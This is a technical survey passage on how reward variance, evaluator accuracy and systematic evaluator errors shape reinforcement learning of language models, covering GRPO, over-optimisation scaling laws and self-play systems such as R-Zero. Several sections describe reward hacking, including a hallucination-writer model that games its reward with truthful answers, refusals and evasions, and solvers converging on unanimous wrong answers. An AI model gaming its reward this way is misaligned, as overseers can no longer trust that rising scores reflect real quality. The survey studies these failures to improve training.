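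Suppose a generator is equally likely to write any of four answers, each better than the one before. One evaluator scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. It orders all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its reward variance is only 0.00000125. A second evaluator scores them 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. It puts the second answer above the third, so its accuracy is 83%, but its reward variance is 0.05, 40,000 times as large. Their variances are comparable only if the evaluators use a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise the scores before comparing reward models.

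Their first theorem sets a minimum on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount:

minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts, using answers from the initial generator. If it falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time needed to make the same progress increases tenfold. The theorem applies to any language model that chooses tokens with softmax, whether progress is measured by the reward model's score or by true quality. The result does not depend on the reward model's accuracy.

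The proof starts from the fact that a small reward variance makes the gradient small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a separate bound for this, showing that the gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the square root of its reward variance. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small when the variance is low. The generator therefore cannot leave the flat region quickly.

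The second theorem shows that a generator can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks almost every pair wrong. In the proof, the accurate model gives the likely answers nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and can put all the others in the wrong order. The generator learns the good answer quickly because that large gap dominates the update. It must already produce that answer occasionally, since the time needed can grow in inverse proportion to the answer's initial probability.

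Razin and colleagues point out that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to slow training and others work well, so accuracy itself does not make an evaluator bad for learning.

The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the generator. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A generator that sometimes writes the first answer and practically never writes the second will learn quickly from the first reward model but can stall for an arbitrarily long time with the second. The result is reversed for a generator with the opposite probabilities.

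A grader who reserves high marks for work that a beginner never produces will give all the beginner's work the same low mark. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting the claim that an expert grader can be too advanced for a beginner. But an equally expert grader who distinguished poor work from very poor work would avoid the problem, so its cause is the marking scale rather than the grader's expertise.

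The theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps. The second and third also assume that each answer has its own adjustable parameter, so learning about one answer teaches the model nothing about similar ones. Real language models generalise between answers, so experiments are important.

### A perfect ranking that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true quality of an answer. They then trained five reward models on preferences consistent with ArmoRM's scores. The five differed in how many of their training prompts came with answers written by Pythia itself rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A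 sixth evaluator kept ArmoRM's ranking of the answers but moved their scores closer together.

| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM's ranking, scores closer together | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
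| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The researchers trained Pythia with each evaluator in three separate runs, each making six passes through the prompts. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group. The evaluator with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111 raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones, including one with an accuracy of 0.660 and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

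After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, and 0.940 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only six evaluators. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the two perfectly accurate evaluators, one of which the researchers built to have low variance. The negative correlation with accuracy is therefore weak evidence about reward models in general.

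In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four published reward models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, as the third theorem predicts. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it increased the score it assigned the most. But because it was inaccurate, true quality did not increase correspondingly.

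Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. True quality levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model, and with enough training it can start to fall because of reward hacking. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the starting model.

Low variance does no harm in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and an evaluator picks the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate evaluator is always best for this. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the evaluator with a variance of 0.111 would pick the same answers as ArmoRM. Low variance is a problem only when training uses the differences between scores to set the size of an update.

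### Pass or fail

For a verifier that returns 1 or 0, reward variance depends only on the generator's success rate. If the generator succeeds with probability p, the mean reward is p. A success lies 1 − p above the mean and a failure lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, when the generator succeeds half the time, and falls to zero when it always or never succeeds.

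GRPO uses only a group of sampled answers, which can all receive the same reward even when the policy's reward variance is above zero. If rewards are binary and each of G independent answers is correct with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Reward variance | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 66% | 4% |
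| 10% | 0.090 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.188 | 10% | almost none |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.8% | almost none |

The figures for success rates of 99%, 95%, 90% and 75% are the same as those for 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, so a verifier gives as little signal to a generator that has mastered a problem as to one that cannot solve it.

Groups of attempts can be unanimous, and so give no gradient, more often than the average success rate suggests. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and found an average success rate of 32.5%. If every problem had that success rate, 56% of groups of two would be unanimous. The actual figure was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of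 groups had no gradient at the worst point of a training run.

Problems of medium difficulty also produce the fastest learning in theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, under GRPO with an error-free verifier, the speed of improvement is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. By this formula, a model improves about 12 times faster on a problem it solves half the time than on one it solves 5% of the time.

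### The proof checker

Proof checkers are the strongest evidence against the idea that an evaluator can be too accurate. Lean never ranks an invalid proof above a valid one. If one prover succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a theorem and another in 50%, the checker is equally accurate for both, but the second prover's rewards have about 25 times the variance. With groups of eight attempts, the first prover gets no update from 92% of its groups, compared with less than 1% for the second. *DAPO* (2025) lists automated theorem proving among the fields where rule-based rewards have been effective. The self-play prover STP depends on statements that its prover can barely prove.

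Making the checker less accurate would not help the weaker prover. Suppose a fault made the checker accept one in ten invalid proofs at random. The prover's apparent success rate would rise from 1% to 10.9%, the reward variance would increase almost tenfold, and the share of unanimous groups would fall from 92% to 40%. But about 91% of the accepted proofs would be invalid, and all the added variance would be noise. If p is the prover's true success rate, the expected reward would be 0.1 + 0.9p. Its slope would be 10% smaller than with the exact checker, so the average update would be slightly weaker.

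The prover stops learning when the checker gives every proof attempt the same verdict. This happens because the theorems are too easy or too hard for the prover, not because the checker is accurate.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores. A group with scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 gets advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as a group with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. *SCOPE* (2026) points out that the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of answers, so their overall size stays constant however close together the scores are.

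With pass-or-fail rewards, the update still shrinks as a group approaches unanimity, but the division makes it shrink less, which shifts training towards very hard and very easy problems. In Bay and Yearick's collection of mathematics problems, those solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it, assuming very large groups. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial problems, each represented by a single adjustable number. The quarter that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Real problems share parameters and can interfere with each other, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

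GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, whether the scores differ because of quality or because of judge error. Suppose a judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true quality of a group's answers has a standard deviation of 0.2, quality accounts for 94% of the variance in the scores. If that standard deviation is 0.01, quality accounts for only 4%. GRPO gives both groups full-sized advantages, so in the second case it makes a full-sized update in an almost random direction. *RAGEN-2* likewise separates the reward into a part that depends on the answer and noise, and associates low reward variance with a low signal-to-noise ratio.

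Razin and colleagues doubt that multiplying all the rewards by a constant would solve the problem, because it enlarges the errors in the estimated gradient along with the gradient itself. In their preliminary experiments, it did not change the results. Sampling more answers per prompt helps because averaging partly cancels random errors.

### When variance is not enough

The first theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that low reward variance makes learning slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) supports the second claim for the simplest policy gradient, proving that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. However, the gradient also depends on how the model's parameters affect the probability of each answer. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) notes that this can differ between prompts, and treats variance as an easily computed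 proxy for the learning signal.

*p1* (2026) supports the variance account with an experiment in prompt optimisation. For each of ten problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it searched separately for better instructions to place before the problem. The reward improved more on problems where it varied more between candidate instructions, and the relationship was roughly linear. But ten problems is a small sample, and choosing instructions is a different task from training a model to reason.

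*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the variance theorems, describes an exception to the simple version of the account. It considers a generator that can write one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and various bad ones, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. It compares training on these rewards with training on an inaccurate version that also gives the mediocre answer −1.

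Suppose the generator initially gives the excellent answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 93% and the bad ones 6%. The true rewards have a variance of 0.18 and the inaccurate ones 0.04, yet the true rewards can lead to slower learning. Under the true rewards, the mediocre answer scores above average and is very common, so training first makes it more common. Once the generator gives it 99.9% of the time and the excellent answer 0.1%, the variance falls to 0.00004 and progress nearly stops. Under the inaccurate rewards, only the excellent answer scores above average, so the generator moves towards it directly.

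Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The slow run still suffers from low variance, but it appears partway through training, so measuring the variance at the start would have pointed to the wrong evaluator. Their proof covers a single prompt and a simplified model in which unrelated answers don't affect each other.

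*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports a more serious difficulty with mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. After training, Qwen2.5 0.5B still solved about 30% of these problems less than 10% of the time, even though it had sometimes solved them during training and received a reward. The same was true of 17% and 22% of the hard problems for two larger models, from the Qwen and Llama families.

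To test whether a shortage of right answers was the cause, the researchers made every group contain exactly one right answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier right answers where necessary. All the groups then had the same variance, but the gap between the two kinds of hard problem remained. Neither groups of 64 answers nor fine-tuning on correct solutions closed it. Chen and colleagues found that the updates from the problems that stayed hard pointed in unusual directions, so progress on other problems helped little with them. The reasoning behind the right answers was also often incoherent.

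Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the analysis on the smallest model and found that these problems do improve, though slowly. Success rates rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 for the other hard problems and 38.0 for easy ones. The set of stubborn problems was also poorly defined, containing 74 or 228 problems depending on how the researchers combined their five training runs. The difference in update directions shrank but did not disappear when they corrected for having fewer right answers to average. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens in training, a fifth of the original limit, so this was not an exact replication.

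"Unlearnable" is therefore too strong, but both papers find that the model learns much less from some problems than from others, even when it occasionally solves them. This fits Bay and Yearick's formula, which multiplies the standard deviation by the difference between the average directions of right and wrong answers. Variance determines the standard deviation but not that difference.

### Remedies for uniform verdicts

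The most direct remedy is to drop groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO does this and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. Without this step, the number of useful groups shrinks as the model improves, and the updates become noisier. With Qwen2.5 32B, the step raised the score on the 2024 AIME problems from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of DAPO's components. The other components were already in place, so the gain may not match what this step would achieve alone.

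Dropping groups does not help the model learn to solve the problems in them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO gives every problem the same number of attempts, so it tends to discard hard problems and concentrate training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes varying the number of attempts instead. Bay and Yearick calculate how many attempts a problem needs for the average update to reach 95% of its size in a very large group. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. A problem that it never solves gives no signal at any group size.

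Nie and colleagues changed the baseline instead. They gave every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, whatever the rest of the group did, so that a unanimous group still produces an update. After 200 training steps on GSM8K, they compared this with standard group advantages:

| Group size | Standard advantages | Fixed advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

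The starting model scored 25.5%. The large difference with groups of four nearly disappears with groups of eight, so increasing the group size provides most of the benefit. Nie and colleagues calculate that, at a success rate of 25% and a group size of four, the fixed advantages make the average update only about 1.4 times as large, a much smaller difference than in the results. They attribute the rest of the difference in results to the updates from unanimous groups, but the experiment does not rule out other effects of changing the advantages. A fixed baseline also provides no information if the model never succeeds, because the updates make whichever wrong answers it happened to write less likely, and on average these updates cancel.

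If eight programs all fail a test suite but pass different numbers of tests, changing the evaluator to give partial credit for each test passed will distinguish them. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewards that can take a range of values for this reason. The risk, described by Shang and colleagues, is that partial credit rewards mediocre answers. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on requests with two formal constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

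The stricter reward is useless if the model never meets both constraints. Shang and colleagues found cases in which partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed. They cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching to the stricter reward later worked best.

A finer scale doesn't guarantee that scores will vary more between answers, either. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) had a model grade 16 answers to each prompt in categories such as accuracy and completeness. The weighted average of all the scores varied less between answers than the score in any single category. Averaging can hide real differences, for example when one answer is more accurate and another is more complete.

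Easier tasks raise the success rate without changing the evaluator. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on easy and medium problems consistently gave the best results, better even than training on the full set, which also included hard problems. Proposers in self-play can supply such tasks automatically. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the same idea to requests without checkable answers, adapting the prompts to the current model so that its answers keep receiving different scores. However, the model may get little practice on the problems it most needs to learn.

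Hints make success on a hard problem more likely without changing the problem. Chakma and colleagues describe methods that give the model the beginning of a solution or other information it would not normally have. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the share of groups of eight in which every attempt gets the same result falls from 92% to 6%. The verifier can stay as strict as before. But the model is learning to solve the problem with help, and the gain is useful only if it carries over to the problem without the hint.

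Other methods take a signal from something besides the verdict. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token when all the rewards in a group are equal. This guarantees an update, but uncertainty does not show which answer is better, so it is not enough reason to expect the update to help.

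## Evaluators that are too weak

An evaluator with high reward variance gives the generator a strong training signal, but if the evaluator is weak, that signal may reward the wrong behavior. The harm depends more on how the evaluator's mistakes are distributed than on how many it makes. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while the generator can learn to exploit systematic ones. If the evaluator is trained on the generator's own answers, each round of training can also reinforce mistakes from the previous round.

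### Random mistakes

A verifier that makes random errors, such as a proof checker that accepts some invalid proofs, still pushes the model in the right direction, only more weakly. This holds as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* calls the difference between these two acceptance rates J and derives that if J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and the errors mainly affect how long this takes. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. For example, a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.4, so wrong answers still eventually die out.

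*Survive or Collapse* cites a supporting experiment from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in which a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the benefit of a clean one. Language-model verifiers are less convenient because their errors depend on things like answer order and prompt wording, and so are not independent.

Errors in an answer key are also harder to average out. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the same wrong one every time, so J is negative for that question, however good the rest of the key is. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a severe version of this by replacing true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, results in most settings stayed close to those with a clean key. Beyond that, they varied a lot. Qwen tolerated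 70% on mathematics and science, but its results on graph problems worsened at 50%, and Llama's results also worsened at 50%.

A good score despite 70% wrong labels may only show that the labels were contributing little, since earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are incorrect. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues instead that noise damages training. It distinguishes wrong answer keys from faulty verifiers, and argues that ordinary engineering can often fix the faults in verifiers.

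### Systematic mistakes

A reward model's errors are consistent. If it overrates confident answers, a generator that tries enough variations will learn to give more confident answers. The reward model's scores then keep rising while true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used them to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

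They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the optimised model from the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets the initial benefit and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that benefit as d grows. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2 and a gold score of 0.6, which is the peak. Choosing the best of about 22,000 gives a d of 3 and a gold score of 0.45, although the proxy rates these answers higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

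Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will average 1 point above the mean in gold score, and answers that score 4 points above will average 2 points above. The noise halves the gain but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had a different distribution or that other kinds of error were involved.

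Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Increasing the generator from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable generator will necessarily exploit a weak evaluator more, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

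Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one:

achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The formula comes from a selection problem. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of n answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows like √(log n), and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation therefore brings no real gain and risks over-optimisation. The limit on the gain rises very slowly with M. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

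They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the square-root formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. The trend persisted when random errors flipped 33.6% of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow rise. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train the generator, so the rule is still unconfirmed for reinforcement learning.

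### Updating the evaluator

A weak evaluator might be good enough if developers retrain it before the generator can exploit it. Generative Adversarial Distillation offers some support for this, since its student models exploited a frozen discriminator within about 300 steps but did not exploit one that kept learning.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea on reward models. Their generator had 410 million parameters, their main proxy reward model had 70 million, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest generator wrote new pairs of answers and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a generator against it.

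This helped considerably. With the first proxy, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. With the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round started from the original generator. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together from round to round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after four.

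Part of the benefit came from more data. The best method trained each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, so the fourth proxy had about four times as many as the first. But training on only the newest comparisons also clearly beat a single round, so labels for the generator's current outputs help too.

Updating the evaluator did not repair a generator that had already degraded. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's generator instead of restarting from the original one, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The generator's answers had become less varied, so later training had a narrower range of answers to choose from. Averaging the old and new generators' parameters recovered some of the lost quality, but not in the worst runs.

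Frequent updates can therefore make up for some of an evaluator's weakness, but in this experiment every update used new labels from the gold model. In SPADE, Liu and colleagues have the model write a new verifier as part of each environment, so the evaluator changes even more often, but SPADE also draws on outside documents and runs the environments as code. An evaluator that learns only from the generator gets no such outside correction.

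### R-Zero and the majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, a paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, built a self-play system with no documents, interpreter or answer key. It starts with two copies of the same model, a proposer (the paper calls it the challenger) and a solver. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the system treats as correct. GRPO trains the proposer for five steps.
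2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 problems. The system labels them in the same way and keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
3. GRPO trains the solver on these problems for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

R-Zero rewards the proposer using the same formula as Test-Time Self-Play, 1 − 2 × |s − ½|, minus a penalty that grows with the share of similar problems in the batch, with a minimum reward of zero. In R-Zero, however, s is only the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, while in Test-Time Self-Play it is the share that pass real tests.

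A majority vote can be right even when most of the answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of a solver's answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over seven different mistakes, a vote over enough answers will pick the right one. The vote fails when the solver makes one particular mistake more often than it answers correctly.

Suppose the problem is to find how many times a day the hour and minute hands of a clock point in the same direction. The right answer is 22, because the hands meet slightly less than once an hour. In ten attempts, the solver gets 24 six times, 22 three times and 23 once. The pseudo-label is therefore 24, and s is 0.6. The proposer's reward is 0.8 before any repetition penalty, and the problem passes the filter. If the solver produces the same mix of answers in training, GRPO gives each answer of 24 an advantage of +0.82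 and each answer of 22 an advantage of −1.22, so the right answer becomes less likely.

Taking more samples makes this worse. If the solver answers 24 with probability 60%, 22 with 30% and 23 with 10%, then 24 wins outright in about 80% of votes with ten answers and in almost all votes with 100. Training then makes the solver answer 24 more often. Once it does so nine times out of ten, the filter discards the problem as too easy, and nothing in the loop will correct the mistake.

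The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, followed by the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model's pseudo-labels. Huang and colleagues estimated this accuracy twice, each time treating a different outside model's answers as correct.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
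| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Label accuracy (GPT-4o) | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Label accuracy (Gemini) | – | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only about one point over the next two rounds and lost 2.6 points in the fourth. The smaller models peaked earlier.

The labels got worse partly because the problems got harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's. The proposer was meant to write harder problems, but the solver's votes were less reliable on them. The two estimates of label accuracy differ by 8 to 14 points, so the decline in accuracy is more certain than the exact figures.

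Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain the later losses, because the smallest model peaked with labels that were 71% accurate, while the largest kept improving until accuracy fell to 49%. The gap was smaller in the rounds when scores first fell, with label accuracy at 53% for the smallest model and 42% for the largest. The smallest model's first loss was also only 0.2 points. Still, training does not seem to fail at any single level of accuracy, and the researchers suspect that a loss of variety also contributes.

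Having one model play both roles made the problem worse. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 after the fourth. By the third round, only 33% of its pseudo-labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

R-Zero is still useful for a few rounds. In the main comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.9 with a trained proposer and 45.0 with an untrained one. When the researchers trained the model on human-labelled problems after R-Zero, it scored up to 2.4 points more than with those problems alone. But R-Zero's evaluator gets worse even though it is updated every round, so frequent updates alone are not enough.

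### Filtering tasks or improving rewards

R-Zero's filter and rewards both rely on agreement among the solver's answers, so its results can't show which of them matters more. *Survive or Collapse* separates the two in a formal model of self-play:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input.
2. An interpreter runs the program and returns the true output, if there is one.
3. A filter decides whether the task enters the training pool.
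4. The solver predicts the output of tasks from the pool, 16 times each.
5. GRPO updates both roles, which share one set of parameters, as in Absolute Zero.

The filter determines which tasks the solver sees, and the rewards shape what it learns from them. The filter admits only programs that run without an error and give the same output twice. With the filter off, the solver sees anything in the right format.

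The solver's reward can be grounded or based on self-consistency. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the true output and 0 otherwise. Under self-consistency, an answer shared by k of the 16 attempts earns k/16. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, which the experiments measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on Python programs and on an artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns a single whole number. The starting model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the artificial language.

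| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
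| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, a solver that never saw a true output did almost as well on Python as one rewarded for matching it. Every Python run without the filter collapsed.

Solvers collapsed in two ways, depending on their reward. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to 1 while their accuracy was close to 0. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the pool filled with programs that had no stable output, such as those whose printed result depends on the arbitrary order of a set. Such programs can't exist in the small language, and there the solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting level even without the filter.

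The paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a filter holds for Python but is too strong in general. An accurate reward prevented collapse when every task had a definite answer, although it did not produce clear learning. The unfiltered runs were also an unusually harsh test, because the proposer earned the maximum reward for a task that nobody can answer, whereas Absolute Zero gives it nothing for such a task. The filter is also an exact evaluator, of tasks instead of answers, so the successful runs still relied on the interpreter.

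Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when the proposer's reward used the true output. The researchers explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver can most easily reach a unanimous answer. Making one part of the loop more accurate can therefore speed up a failure caused by another part. In the small language, however, the run with the more accurate proposer reward ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

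The filter also had to be fairly strict. The researchers let through a fraction ε of the invalid programs. They gave the solver the agreement reward and based the proposer's reward on its own claimed outputs. At an ε of 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at an ε of 0.20, but fell to 0.004 at 0.40. Despite this collapse, the average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level.

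In self-play, bad tasks that pass the filter also train the proposer, which then writes more of them. *Rate or Fate?* assumes a fixed set of problems, so a filter that should be safe by its measure may not be safe in self-play. One example is a filter that admits every valid program and 40% of invalid ones, which has a J of 0.6.

A strict filter does not keep training going indefinitely. By the end of the run with no leaks, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool, and progress had stalled. Admitting some invalid programs did not help, and the researchers suggest bringing in tasks from outside instead.

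### Self-play without an exact checker

An interpreter can reject an invalid program, but many tasks have no equivalent check. *Hallucination Self-Play* addresses one such task, detecting hallucinations, which are claims that a source document contradicts or does not support. One copy of a base model, the detector, looks for hallucinations, and another copy writes answers that contain them. The detector is both the evaluator and the model that the researchers want to improve. The writer's reward is one minus the fraction of ten attempts in which the detector catches the hallucination, or zero if the detector never catches it, as in Absolute Zero.

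The writer can cheat by giving a truthful answer. The detector will rarely flag it, so the reward is high, and the answer enters the detector's training data with the wrong label. To prevent this, the system gives a reward only if the answer leaves out the correct response given in an existing question set, or mentions a name that appears in neither the question nor the documents. It also penalises refusals and evasive answers, because the writer learned to get past the first two checks with them.

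Without the two checks, the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0, and none of the ten answers that the researchers examined contained a hallucination. With all the safeguards, the average reward was 0.29, and nine of the ten answers examined contained one. These samples are small, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

Over three rounds, the detector's F1 score on RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers with hallucinations marked by people, rose from 67.4 to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3. F1 combines the share of hallucinations the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Reinforcement learning on the human labels alone reached 70.1, and GPT-4o scored 74.5. As in R-Zero, the gains shrank each round, but the score did not fall within the three rounds.

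In another experiment, the researchers kept the writer fixed. The detector's average score on a broader set of tests rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round, then fell to 73.6 in the second. When the writer kept learning, the score reached 83.8 and then 84.4. Repeatedly updating the detector on the output of a fixed writer therefore made it worse, even though the total amount of detector training was the same in both cases.

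Only the detector's written explanations are learned without external supervision, although the paper describes the whole process this way. The detector's first training examples were selected using hallucinations marked by humans, and the answer key to an existing set of questions determines whether the writer is rewarded. Both checks are crude, since an answer can leave out the expected response without being false, and a new name it introduces can be correct. But unlike R-Zero's majority vote, they give the loop some information that neither model produced.

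## Whether judging stays ahead of generating

R-Zero stopped improving partly because its evaluator, a vote among the solver's own answers, became less reliable as the problems got harder. Any loop in which a model learns from its own judgments has a similar risk. The loop works only while the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, and every round of training makes it better at producing them.

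### Measuring the lead

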